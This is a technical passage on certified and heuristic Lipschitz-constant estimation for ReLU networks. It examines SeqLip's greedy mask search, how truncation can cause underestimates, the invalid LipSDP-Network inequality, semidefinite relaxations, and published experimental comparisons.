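For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux replace the exhaustive search with gradient ascent on the mask and call the result Greedy SeqLip. The gradient has a simple form. Let y and x be the leading left and right singular vectors of A·diag(σ)·B. The norm is then

N(σ) = yᵀ · A · diag(σ) · B · x = Σ_i σ_i · (Aᵀy)_i · (Bx)_i.

A small change in σ also changes y and x. But these already maximize the expression among all unit vectors, so their movement has no first-order effect. The derivative with respect to one mask entry is therefore

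∂N/∂σ_i = (Aᵀy)_i · (Bx)_i.

The first factor is unit i's contribution to the output direction y, and the second is the signal the unit receives from the most stretched direction. If the two have the same sign, increasing the mask entry raises the norm. If the signs differ, the unit cancels part of the other units' output, so gradient ascent lowers its mask entry. The formula requires a unique largest singular value because the norm may not be differentiable where the top two are equal.

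The power method computes both singular vectors, so a single run gives the derivatives for all n units. Scaman and Virmaux don't specify a starting mask or a step size. The procedure below is one that fits their description.

1. Choose a starting mask.
2. Run the power method on A·diag(σ)·B to find x and y.
3. Compute the n products (Aᵀy)_i·(Bx)_i and move σ a short way in that direction.
4. Set any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1.
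5. Repeat from step 2 until the mask stops changing, and record the norm.

The program does this for every hidden layer and multiplies the recorded norms.

Convexity makes the exhaustive search exact, but it is a disadvantage for gradient ascent because a convex function can have many separate peaks at the corners of the cube. Consider a network with hidden weights 1 and 3 and output weights 1 and −1. Its norm is |σ_1 − 3σ_2|, which reaches its maximum of 3 at the mask (0, 1). From (1/2, 1/2), the gradient is (−1, 3), and the ascent reaches the maximum. From (1, 0), the gradient is (1, −3). The mask's first entry can't rise further and its second can't fall, so the ascent stops at once with a norm of 1. When the ascent ends on a lower peak like this one, the product of the norms can fall below the true Lipschitz constant.

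The ascent can also be done without a step size. Jumping straight to the mask that turns on every unit with a positive derivative and turns off the rest never lowers the norm, because N is convex and equals the sum of σ_i times N's i-th partial derivative. Each jump lands on one of finitely many masks of zeros and ones, so the norm must eventually stop rising. This version can get stuck on the same peaks, and in the example it also stays at (1, 0).

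The word "greedy" could also describe another local search, which flips one unit at a time and keeps the flip if the norm rises. From (1, 0), turning on the second unit raises the norm from 1 to 2, and turning off the first then raises it to 3. This search can escape from a mask where gradient ascent stops, because it computes the norm after each flip instead of relying on the slope at the current mask. It can still get stuck if an improvement requires flipping two units together. It also takes more computation, since trying every unit once requires n spectral norms, whereas the gradient requires one run of the power method.

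### Keeping the 200 strongest directions

Before the search, SeqLip needs the singular value decomposition of every inner layer, because it divides that layer's singular values between two pairs. It can use the weights of the first and last layers directly, because M_1 differs from U_1·S_1 only by an orthogonal matrix, as does M_K from S_K·V_Kᵀ.

Another NeurIPS reviewer worried that these decompositions would require a lot of computation for wide layers. They are impractical for convolutions on larger images. For the 200,704-by-200,704 matrix described earlier, storing U and V as 32-bit numbers would take about 320 gigabytes, and the decomposition would require at least 8 × 10¹⁵ multiplications.

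Scaman and Virmaux therefore keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and the corresponding directions. In the example, this reduces the storage to about 320 megabytes. They find the directions one at a time with the power method, excluding those already found. Running the convolution once takes about 116 million multiplications, so finding 200 directions with 100 power steps each takes about 5 × 10¹² multiplications, less than a thousandth of the number needed for the full decomposition.

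After truncation, A has 200 rows and B has 200 columns, so A·diag(σ)·B is a 200-by-200 matrix however wide the layer is. This makes each norm faster to compute, but the mask still has one entry for every hidden unit, so the number of zero-one masks doesn't change. Because truncation deletes rows and columns, it can lower the maximum but not raise it.

Truncating the matrices much further would make exhaustive search possible again. With only two directions kept on each side, the signs of Aᵀy and Bx could form at most 2n² different masks, or 20,000 for 100 units, by the same sector-counting argument used for networks with two inputs. With 200 directions on each side, the corresponding bound is too large to be useful.

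### Cost compared with AutoLip

The table compares the steps for dense layers with 1,000 units, using 100 power steps wherever the power method appears. It counts multiplications only.

| Step | Multiplications | Relative to one AutoLip norm |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLip: spectral norm of one layer | 200 million | 1 |
| SeqLip: full decomposition of one inner layer | at least 1 billion | at least 5 |
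| Greedy SeqLip: one ascent step, full matrices | 400 million | 2 |
| Greedy SeqLip: one ascent step, 200 directions | 80 million | 0.4 |
| Exact SeqLip: all masks for one hidden layer | about 10³⁰¹ spectral norms | about 10³⁰¹ |

An ascent step with full matrices takes about twice as much computation as an AutoLip norm because each power step multiplies by two matrices and their transposes. Fifty ascent steps therefore take as much computation as about 100 AutoLip norms, or about 20 with truncated matrices. The mask changes little between steps, so starting each run of the power method from the previous x and y reduces the computation further.

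For a trained network, these computations are done only once. During training, the weights change at every step, and so do the decompositions. Tsuzuku and colleagues track each layer's spectral norm with a single power step per update, which takes far less computation than recomputing 200 directions per layer and repeating the mask search.

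## When the estimate can fall below the true constant

Exact SeqLip is a certified upper bound on L(f), but its practical versions use local search and truncation, which can only lower the estimate. The result can fall below L(f) even for networks with two or three hidden units.

### A search that stops at the wrong mask

Consider the network

f(x) = 3·relu(x) − 2·relu(x+1) − 2·relu(x+1),

which has three hidden units, each with an input weight of 1. Between x = −1 and x = 0, only the two units with negative output weights are on. The slope there is −4, and L(f) = 4. The product bound is √3 · √17, or about 7.14.

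For a mask (σ_1, σ_2, σ_3), the norm is |3σ_1 − 2σ_2 − 2σ_3|. Exact SeqLip checks all eight masks of zeros and ones and returns the correct value of 4, from the mask (0, 1, 1). Gradient ascent can instead stop at (1, 0, 0), where the norm is 3. The gradient there is (3, −2, −2), but the mask's first entry is already at its maximum of 1 and the others are at their minimum of 0. Flipping one entry lowers the norm to 1 or less, and flipping two lowers it to 2 or less, so reaching 4 from this mask requires flipping all three.

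An estimate of 3 can produce a false certificate. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever f(x) is above −3.5. At x = −1 the output is 0, so with an estimate of 3 the answer would be certified for all changes to x of up to 3.5/3, or about 1.17. But the output falls at a rate of 4, so the answer changes at a distance of 0.875.

A small-step ascent climbs to (1, 0, 0) if 3σ_1 is larger than 2σ_2 + 2σ_3 in the starting mask, and to (0, 1, 1) otherwise. If the starting entries are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the search ends at the wrong peak, (1, 0, 0), with probability 25/72, or about 35%. Starting with every entry at 1/2 would give the right answer for this network.

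That starting mask fails for another network, which has two inputs and no biases:

f(x) = relu(5x_1 + x_2) + relu(−5x_1 + x_2).

The norm is now the length of σ_1·(5, 1) + σ_2·(−5, 1). At (1/2, 1/2), the two large components cancel and the gradient is the same for both units. The ascent therefore turns both units on, which gives the vector (0, 2) and a norm of 2. With only one unit on, the norm is √26, or about 5.10. The two rows of input weights are linearly independent, so L(f) is also √26. An ascent that starts with both units on never moves. A random start usually avoids this underestimate, but random starts failed 35% of the time for the three-unit network.

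The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a network can have 101 hidden units, all with input weight 1, where one unit has output weight 1 and the other 100 have output weight −1. If only the unit with the positive output weight is on, the norm is 1, and neither gradient ascent nor switching any single unit on or off can raise it. With suitable biases, the true constant is 100.

Repeating the search from many starting masks and keeping the largest norm makes such failures less likely. For the three-unit network, a set of ten random starts fails entirely about once in 39,000 tries. Calculating this rate requires knowing how often a start leads to the right peak, which nobody knows for a wide trained layer.

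Scaman and Virmaux compared their greedy search with exact SeqLip and found errors of at most 1% wherever they could compute the exact optimum. In their ten-layer network with 20 units per hidden layer, the greedy value was 2463.36 and the exact value was 2463.44. These checks are encouraging, but they cover only layers narrow enough for exhaustive search, where the greedy search is unnecessary. Small errors also multiply across searches, so if each of nine searches lost 1%, the product would be 8.6% too low.

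### Directions that truncation throws away

Truncation can cause an underestimate even when the mask search is perfect. Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with

M_1 = diag(1, 0.9) and M_2 = diag(0.1, 1).

The network computes 0.1·relu(x_1) and 0.9·relu(x_2), so its Lipschitz constant is 0.9. If SeqLip keeps one direction per layer, it keeps the first coordinate of M_1 and the second of M_2. No mask can move a signal from one coordinate to the other, so every mask gives an estimate of 0, which would mean that the output never changes. The estimate is too low because SeqLip discards the second coordinate of M_1, which M_1 scales almost as much as the first and M_2 scales ten times as much.

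In Scaman and Virmaux's digit classifiers, the repeated middle convolutions act on 1,600 values, so keeping 200 directions discards seven out of every eight. The paper doesn't report how large the discarded singular values were.

One can restore an upper bound by accounting for the discarded singular values. With a pair's matrix written as A·diag(σ)·B, as in the previous section, this takes four further numbers:

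- p is the norm of A, and α is the largest entry that truncation removed from A's diagonal factor S_(k+1).
- q is the norm of B, and β is the largest entry that truncation removed from B's diagonal factor S_k.

Separating the kept directions from the discarded ones divides the pair's matrix into four blocks. If m is the maximum norm of the truncated problem, the block norms are at most m, p·β, α·q and α·β. The inequality that repaired the proof of the alignment theorem applies to these blocks too, so for every mask

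‖A·diag(σ)·B‖ ≤ √(m² + p²β² + α²q² + α²β²).

In the example, m = 0, p = q = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The corrected value is √0.8281 = 0.91, slightly above the true constant of 0.9.

The correction adds more to the estimate between inner layers, because their diagonal factors contain square roots. If both layers have a largest singular value of 1 and a largest discarded singular value of t, the corrected value is √(m² + 2t + t²). The table assumes that m, the maximum of the truncated problem, is 0.5.

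| Largest discarded singular value | Corrected value for one pair | Increase over nine such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.502 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.520 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.678 | 16-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.970 | 388-fold |

Once t exceeds √2 − 1 (about 0.41), the corrected value is above the product bound for every m. Wide layers can easily exceed this limit. In a random 1,000 by 1,000 Gaussian matrix, the 201st singular value is about 69% of the largest, so keeping 200 directions would give no certified improvement.

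The correction accounts only for the error from truncation. It requires the true maximum m of the truncated problem, or an upper bound on m, and a greedy search provides neither. It also requires upper bounds on p, q, α and β, which the power method doesn't provide.

### Networks whose constant is exactly 1

Researchers usually compare Lipschitz estimators with one another, because they don't know the right answer. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, built ReLU networks for which they did know it. Each weight matrix has the form

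M_k = O_k · S_k · O_(k−1)ᵀ,

where O_k is a random orthogonal matrix and S_k is diagonal. The first entry of S_k is 1 and the others are random numbers between 0 and 1. For every layer, the construction flips the signs of rows of O_k until its first column has no negative entries. All layers have the same width, and the biases are zero.

The first column of O_k is then both the strongest output direction of layer k and the strongest input direction of layer k+1. Since it has no negative entries, ReLU leaves it unchanged. An input of length 1 along the first column of O_0 therefore keeps its length through every layer, so L(f) is at least 1. All spectral norms are 1, so the product bound is also 1, and the true constant must be exactly 1.

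For each combination of width and depth, Piat and colleagues built one network and ran four estimators on it:

- LipSDP-Network, the variant of LipSDP with the most constraints;
- SeqLip with a greedy optimizer;
- SeqLip with a genetic optimizer, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate masks;
- random sampling of pairs of inputs, which gives a lower bound.

The results are colour maps without printed values, and they show single runs instead of averages to expose failures. On the smaller networks, LipSDP-Network and genetic SeqLip both appeared close to 1, but greedy SeqLip was often wrong. On larger networks, the accuracy of genetic SeqLip depended on the number of parameters, and networks with similar values of depth times squared width gave similar results.

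Piat and colleagues conclude that SeqLip's value should be treated carefully because it depends so much on the optimizer. The construction supports the stronger conclusion that, apart from rounding, every wrong value greedy SeqLip returned was an underestimate of the true constant. Exact SeqLip lies between L(f) and the product bound, which are both 1, so no choice of masks can give more than 1.

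These failures were also easy to avoid. With every unit on, the orthogonal matrices between two neighbouring layers cancel, and the pair's matrix becomes a product of diagonal matrices with norm 1. A search that starts from the all-ones mask therefore starts at the correct answer. AutoLip also returns 1, without any search. The test shows that a mask optimizer can miss an easy maximum, but it can't show whether SeqLip improves on AutoLip, because AutoLip is already exact on these networks. Piat and colleagues expected greedy methods to do exceptionally well on such networks and warned against using these networks to rank estimators.

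The genetic optimizer doesn't make SeqLip a certified bound either. Piat and colleagues note that the optimizer finds the optimum after enough iterations, but one can't tell whether a finite run has found it unless one already knows the optimum, as they did.

### LipSDP-Network is not a true upper bound

Piat and colleagues call greedy and genetic SeqLip "false" upper bounds, meaning they approximate an upper bound without a guarantee. They list LipSDP-Network as a "true" one, which is wrong because *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* had already disproved that variant's theorem in 2020.

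Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP in three variants. All of them describe how a change in the network's input changes each hidden unit. If the value entering a ReLU unit changes by p_i, its output changes by some h_i between 0 and p_i. This gives the inequality

h_i · (p_i − h_i) ≥ 0.

LipSDP-Neuron uses one such inequality for each unit. LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of units, replacing p_i with p_i − p_j and h_i with h_i − h_j. The added inequality can fail because these are differences between changes in the units' inputs and outputs. It would hold for differences between the inputs and outputs themselves, because relu(a) − relu(b) always lies between 0 and a − b.

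In the 2020 paper's counterexample, the input to one ReLU unit changes from −1.5 to 0 and the input to a second changes from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, while the outputs change by 0 and 1. The difference between the input changes is 0.5, but the difference between the output changes is −1, which is not between 0 and 0.5.

The false inequality can make a varying function look constant. In the ramp relu(x) − relu(x−1) from the first section, both units have the same input weight, so p_1 = p_2. The pairwise inequality then becomes −(h_1 − h_2)² ≥ 0, which forces h_1 = h_2, so the network's output would never change. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive number as an upper bound for the ramp, whose true constant is 1. It fails for the same reason on the cosine-like network in the 2020 paper, tanh(x+1) − tanh(x−1) − 0.5.

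LipSDP-Neuron leaves out the pairwise inequalities and remains valid. A method without a valid proof can still give accurate values, as LipSDP-Network apparently did on Piat and colleagues' test networks. Greedy SeqLip can also give accurate values without such a proof.

### Why the literature disagrees about SeqLip

Fazlyab and colleagues write that the greedy algorithm "may underapproximate the Lipschitz constant". Yet in the same passage, they count SeqLip among the only two other methods they know of that give nontrivial upper bounds on deeper networks. Latorre and colleagues describe SeqLip as a heuristic that provides no true upper bounds and is therefore unsuitable for certifying robustness.

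The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues takes the opposite view, saying that SeqLip produces certified global bounds. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the review's text, makes the same claim but says elsewhere that SeqLip and similar methods "remain approximate". Scaman and Virmaux add to the confusion by listing greedy values under "upper bounds" in their tables, although they call their AlexNet figure an upper bound approximation.

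Most of the disagreement arises because authors mean different versions of SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues' warning is correct for the greedy search. Latorre and colleagues' statement holds for the version that people can run on wide networks, but not for exact SeqLip. Luo uses the same name for another quantity. The formula in the thesis is the alignment theorem.

The theorem's formula needs no mask search, so its value is certified if the singular values and vectors it uses are accurate enough. For the network relu(5x_1 + x_2) + relu(−5x_1 + x_2), the sharper form of the theorem for first and last layers gives 5.29. The true constant is 5.10, the product bound is 10, and the greedy search could return 2.

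| Version | What it guarantees in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Exact SeqLip with full matrices | An upper bound on L(f) |
| The alignment theorem's formula | An upper bound on exact SeqLip, and so on L(f) |
| Exact search on truncated matrices | An upper bound only after the correction for discarded directions |
| Greedy SeqLip, with full or truncated matrices | A lower bound on exact SeqLip, which may be above or below L(f) |

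### Slack can hide an underestimate

In practice, Greedy SeqLip may well be above the true constant most of the time. Exact SeqLip is often much larger than L(f), so a greedy search can return a value below exact SeqLip that is still above L(f). In the three-layer example with M_2 = diag(4, 1), exact SeqLip is 5 and the true constant is 3. If both searches missed the lower unit, each would record a norm of 2. The product, 4, is below exact SeqLip but still a valid upper bound.

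The margin between the greedy estimate and the true constant is much larger for the trained ten-layer network. Scaman and Virmaux used a fine grid over the network's two inputs to estimate the true constant at 17.1, about 1/144 of the greedy value. To bring the product down to 17.1, the nine searches would have to underestimate the maximum norm by about 42% on average. Errors of that size seem unlikely when the measured total error was 0.003%.

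This argument requires a good estimate of L(f). A grid provides one for a network with two inputs, but not for an image classifier with hundreds. Without such an estimate, one can't tell how far exact SeqLip exceeds L(f). Exact SeqLip equals L(f) for the three-unit and two-unit networks above, and Piat and colleagues' construction removes the excess at any depth. In these cases, if the search misses the maximum, the result falls below L(f).

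One also cannot prove that the excess is large enough by showing that L(f) is below the greedy value, because that proof would itself be a certified upper bound on L(f) and would make the greedy search unnecessary.

### A certified bound on the worst mask

A safer way to avoid exhaustive search is to solve an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large as the original's. The semidefinite program by Wang and colleagues does this for two-layer networks with one output. Algorithms can solve semidefinite programs, which are optimization problems over matrices, in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy.

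Let g_i be the input weights of hidden unit i multiplied by its output weight. The task is to find the mask σ of zeros and ones that maximizes the length of σ_1·g_1 + … + σ_n·g_n.

1. Introduce signs τ_0, τ_1, …, τ_n, each either 1 or −1. Set σ_i to 1 if τ_i equals τ_0 and to 0 otherwise.
2. The length to maximize is now ½ · ‖(τ_1 + τ_0)·g_1 + … + (τ_n + τ_0)·g_n‖. Its square depends on the signs only through the products τ_i·τ_j.
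3. Replace each sign by a vector of length 1 in a space of up to n+1 dimensions, and each product τ_i·τ_j by the inner product of the corresponding vectors.
4. Maximize over these vectors.

Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so every mask is still a candidate. The extra candidates cannot lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound on the formal global Lipschitz constant.

To see why the result is at most √(π/2) times the formal constant, take the best vectors t_0, …, t_n and choose a random hyperplane through the origin. Give each vector the sign 1 or −1 according to its side of the hyperplane. The average product of two such signs is

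(2/π) · arcsin⟨t_i, t_j⟩.

The coefficients form a positive semidefinite matrix, and so do the differences arcsin⟨t_i, t_j⟩ − ⟨t_i, t_j⟩, so replacing every arcsin with its argument can't raise the weighted sum in the objective. The average squared length is therefore at least 2/π times its relaxed value, and at least one mask gives a squared length no smaller than the average. Wang and colleagues take this factor from a 1998 theorem by Yurii Nesterov. The rounding also produces actual masks, which give a lower bound on the worst mask's norm in addition to the upper bound.

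No polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor for all such networks unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Briët, Regev and Saket, who proved this for the problem of choosing signs τ_i to maximize the length of τ_1·g_1 + … + τ_n·g_n. A network can represent that problem with two hidden units for each g_i that have opposite output weights. The difference between the two units' mask entries can be 1 or −1, like the sign τ_i. This limit describes the worst case, but the relaxation can be much more accurate on a given network.

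### Applying the relaxation to SeqLip's pairs

A pair of layers in SeqLip has the form of a two-layer network, x ↦ A·relu(B·x), usually with many outputs. LipSDP-Neuron matches Wang and colleagues' program when there is one output, and it also handles several outputs. Neither Fazlyab and colleagues nor Scaman and Virmaux use LipSDP-Neuron to bound SeqLip's pairs, but the derivation is short.

Look for nonnegative numbers λ_1, …, λ_n and a number ρ such that, for all vectors x and h,

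‖A·h‖² + 2·Σ_i λ_i · h_i · ((B·x)_i − h_i) ≤ ρ · ‖x‖².

For any mask, set h = diag(σ)·B·x. Each h_i then lies between 0 and (B·x)_i, so no term of the sum is negative. Dropping the sum leaves

‖A·diag(σ)·B·x‖² ≤ ρ · ‖x‖².

So √ρ is an upper bound on the pair's norm for every mask. A semidefinite program finds the smallest possible ρ, and multiplying the values of √ρ for all pairs gives a certified upper bound on exact SeqLip. This product never exceeds the ordinary product bound, because setting every λ_i to ‖A‖² allows ρ = ‖A‖²·‖B‖².

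In the three-layer example, the first pair has A = diag(2, 1) and B = (1, 1)ᵀ. With λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 1, the left side becomes

8·h_1·x − 4·h_1² + 2·h_2·x − h_2²,

which is at most 4x² + x² = 5x². This proves that no mask gives a norm above √5. The second pair also has a relaxed value of √5, so the certified product is 5, the same as exact SeqLip.

For a faster version, one can require all the λ_i to have the same value λ, as LipSDP-Layer does within each layer. For any λ above ‖A‖²/2, maximizing the left side over h gives the upper bound

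λ · ‖(2λ·I − AᵀA)^(−1/2) · B‖.

The search then involves a single number instead of one per hidden unit. The table shows these certified bounds for the networks on which the practical versions of SeqLip failed. The second column of numbers gives the values those versions can return.

| Network | True constant | Failed estimate | Separate λ_i | Common λ | Alignment theorem | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
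| Three units, output weights 3, −2, −2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.07 | 4 | 7.14 |
| relu(5x_1 + x_2) + relu(−5x_1 + x_2) | 5.099 | 2 | 5.103 | 5.103 | 5.29 | 10 |
| diag(1, 0.9) followed by diag(0.1, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 |

These networks are tiny, and the factor of √(π/2) doesn't cover pairs with several inputs and several outputs, so the relaxation could be looser on wide layers.

Applying LipSDP-Neuron to the whole network never gives a larger bound than relaxing the pairs separately. Multiplying each pair's inequality by the values of ρ for all later pairs and adding the results cancels the terms for the layers in between. This gives a valid solution of the program for the whole network, with the same bound. The only advantage of solving the pairs separately is that the programs are smaller and can run in parallel.

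Even a single pair can take a long time. Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. The first convolution in Scaman and Virmaux's digit classifiers is larger still, with 4,608 units.

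## How tight the estimates are in experiments

Scaman and Virmaux tested both algorithms on networks with two inputs, where the true Lipschitz constant can be approximated by computing the Jacobian's norm on a fine grid of inputs. They drew a random smooth function of two variables, sampled it at 15,000 points, and trained ReLU networks of four depths to fit it. Every hidden layer had 20 units, so the exhaustive mask search was feasible and the SeqLip values below are exact. The last three columns are ratios calculated from their results.

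| Layers | AutoLip | Exact SeqLip | Grid search | AutoLip ÷ SeqLip | Saving per activation layer | SeqLip ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 1.17 | 10 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 2.3 | 1.15 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 1.26 | 144 |

With random singular vectors and negligible singular-value ratios, SeqLip would lower AutoLip's bound by a factor of π per activation layer, or about 30,000 across the ten-layer network's nine activation layers. In the experiment, it lowered the bound by a factor of 7.8. Even exact SeqLip could not have reached 30,000 on this network, because it can't fall below the true constant and AutoLip's bound is only about 1,100 times the grid value, or 2.2 per activation layer. On a logarithmic scale, SeqLip removed between 21% and 29% of AutoLip's overestimate at each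 depth.

The remaining error grows quickly with depth. The four-layer and seven-layer networks have almost the same grid value, but SeqLip's bound is six times larger for the seven-layer network. Comparing SeqLip bounds across depths can therefore badly mislead readers about which network is more sensitive.

A grid search can miss a small region with a steeper slope, so the grid value is a lower bound on L(f), and the factor of 144 may be somewhat too high.

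Scaman and Virmaux report that the greedy search's error is at most 0.01% in these simulations, and elsewhere in the paper they give 1%. The two figures are compatible, but both come from layers of at most about 20 units.

One reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's paper considered an improvement of one order of magnitude "not that significant", because AutoLip probably overestimates by much more. The ten-layer result supports this objection. Another reviewer found the two-dimensional test too small and the convolutional networks somewhat shallow, and objected that the submitted version claimed a tenfold improvement when the experiments showed at most a sixfold one. The published version claims "up to a factor of 8", which matches the ten-layer result.

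A third reviewer asked whether real data ever come close to the worst case, or whether the steepest inputs are unnatural. In these small networks they do come close, since the largest Jacobian norm at the data points was between 59% and 95% of the grid value.

### Convolutional networks and AlexNet

Scaman and Virmaux also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They used Greedy SeqLip with 200 singular values per layer. A grid search over 784 pixels is impossible, so the best available lower bound comes from simulated annealing, a random search that gradually concentrates on promising inputs.

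| Layers | AutoLip | Greedy SeqLip | Saving | Saving per activation layer | Annealing | Greedy SeqLip ÷ annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 2.4 | 1.24 | 22.2 | 15 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 3.3 | 1.22 | 43.6 | 83 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 5.4 | 1.21 | 107.8 | 7,600 |

The savings per activation layer are similar to those of the small networks, but the last column is harder to interpret because annealing can miss the steepest slopes. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, it found a slope of only 5.77, which is a third of the grid value and less than the 10.04 found at the data points. It may fall further short with 784 inputs. The true constant of the ten-layer convolutional network could be anywhere between 108 and 4.5 million.

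For AlexNet, AutoLip gave an estimate of 36.2 million and Greedy SeqLip gave 5.45 million, which is lower by a factor of 6.6. Spread over AlexNet's seven activation layers, that is a factor of about 1.31 per layer. Each of the network's three max-pooling layers needs a factor of 2. If Scaman and Virmaux gave these layers the constant 1, as they do in their general discussion, a certified product bound would be eight times the AutoLip figure, or about 290 million.

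Even the lowest of these values is too large for useful certification. If AlexNet's top score exceeds the runner-up by 10, a constant of 5.45 million gives a certified radius of 0.0000013. Changing one colour value of one pixel by the smallest step in an ordinary image file changes the input by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 3,000 times that radius.

These reductions may also be partly errors, because missing a mask or discarding a direction lowers the estimate. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for the convolutional networks or AlexNet.

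### Comparison with exact local constants

Jordan and Dimakis tested Lipschitz estimators against exact values computed with their algorithm, LipMIP. It encodes the network and its gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables indicate which ReLU units are on. LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case but can handle small networks.

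For the MNIST comparison, they trained 20 networks to distinguish ones from sevens, each with three hidden layers of 20 units. They computed the networks' Lipschitz constants over small boxes in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. They also trained networks with ten inputs on synthetic data and computed their constants over the whole unit cube. The table gives the average relative errors and running times.

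| Method | What the method guarantees | MNIST error | MNIST time | Synthetic error | Synthetic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | nothing | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact value | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network | nothing | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
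| Greedy SeqLip | nothing | +120% | 0.022 s | +99% | 0.016 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 1 ms | +997% | under 1 ms |

CLEVER extrapolates from the largest gradients in random samples, and FastLip uses the range of values each unit can take within the region. Jordan and Dimakis list LipSDP-Network as an upper bound, but a counterexample has since disproved the theorem behind it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by using a diagonal matrix of multipliers, as LipSDP-Neuron does.

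Random sampling gives the lowest estimates in both experiments, but it would be the worst choice for a robustness certificate, because a lower estimate is better only if it is still an upper bound. CLEVER's estimate is too high in one experiment and too low in the other, so the direction of its error can't be determined from its value alone.

On the MNIST networks, Greedy SeqLip's estimate was less than 3% above LipSDP-Network's and took about a thousandth of the time to compute. On the synthetic networks, its estimate was 43% higher than LipSDP-Network's.

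The errors don't directly measure how loose SeqLip is, because the exact constants apply only within a box and use the largest change in any coordinate as the size of an input change. SeqLip estimates a global constant for Euclidean distance. Jordan and Dimakis converted its estimate by multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. This factor is 28 for 784 pixels.

We can still bound SeqLip's own error, because the global Euclidean constant multiplied by √d is at least as large as the exact local constant. If the converted SeqLip value averages 2.2 times the local constant, the original value averages at most 2.2 times L(f). For the synthetic networks, the limit is 2.0. Both limits are below the factor of 3.3 for the four-layer network in the 2018 experiments, which has the same number of activation layers.

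The ratio of SeqLip to the product bound also varied more than in the 2018 experiments. Judging by the average errors, SeqLip lowered the product bound by a factor of about 1.4 on the MNIST networks and 5.5 on the synthetic ones, or 1.13 and 1.77 per activation layer. The 2018 range of 1.15 to 1.31 therefore does not hold in general.

In another MNIST experiment, Jordan and Dimakis measured input changes by the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Greedy SeqLip's error rose to more than 16,000%, which made its value almost 16 times the product bound. SeqLip can't exceed the product bound for Euclidean distance, so the excess must come from the conversion to the new distance, in which Jordan and Dimakis multiplied the SeqLip and LipSDP values by √d, or 28. This factor was unnecessary. A Euclidean bound is already valid for the new distance because a vector's Euclidean length is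 never greater than the sum of its absolute entries. Without the factor, SeqLip's error is about 495%, compared with 961% for the product bound.

LipMIP also found that the absolute errors of the faster estimators grew during training. In one comparison of training methods, penalizing the squared weights gave a larger true Lipschitz constant than no penalty. Smaller weights tend to lower the product bound, so an estimate built from weight norms could have wrongly indicated that the penalty reduced the constant.

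A direct test of SeqLip would need exact Euclidean constants. *LipBaB* (2021) introduced an algorithm that can compute them for ReLU networks, both locally and globally. The algorithm also works for every other p-norm, including the two that LipMIP uses.

### LipSDP and the "naive lower bound"

Fazlyab and colleagues compared SeqLip with LipSDP, using Euclidean distance throughout, on networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST to more than 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both SeqLip and the method of Combettes and Pesquet. The results are plotted without printed values, so the size of the difference is uncertain. LipSDP-Neuron is a certified upper bound, so when it is also lower than SeqLip's greedy estimate, speed is the only reason to use the greedy estimate.

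They went further and concluded that LipSDP-Neuron almost matched the true constants. Their evidence was a "naive lower bound", the norm of the weight matrices multiplied together without any activation functions:

‖M_K · M_(K−1) · … · M_1‖.

For ReLU networks, this isn't a lower bound on L(f). Consider again

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

Multiplying the matrices gives 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, but the constant is 1, because the two units are never on together.

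Multiplying the weight matrices corresponds to choosing the mask with every unit on, so the result is a lower bound on the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is a lower bound on L(f) only under further conditions, such as when some region of inputs turns every unit on. With biases of 1 on both units, the example becomes relu(x+1) − relu(−x+1), which has slope 2 between −1 and 1, and the formula is correct. It is also correct for tanh networks without biases, because every activation has slope 1 at x = 0.

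LipSDP-Neuron doesn't use biases, so its value can't be below the formal constant. This gives

naive lower bound ≤ formal global Lipschitz constant ≤ LipSDP-Neuron.

If the two ends nearly coincide, LipSDP-Neuron is close to the best bound anyone can certify from the weights alone, but the true constants of the MNIST networks could still be much smaller.

Latorre and colleagues found a trained network whose true constant is close to a certified bound. Their MNIST network had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, with 95% of its weights removed. They measured input changes by the largest change in any coordinate and considered only the score for the digit 8. Sampling 50,000 inputs gave a lower bound of 84.2, and their polynomial optimization method, LiPopt, gave a certified upper bound of 88.3. The product of the layer constants was 691.5.

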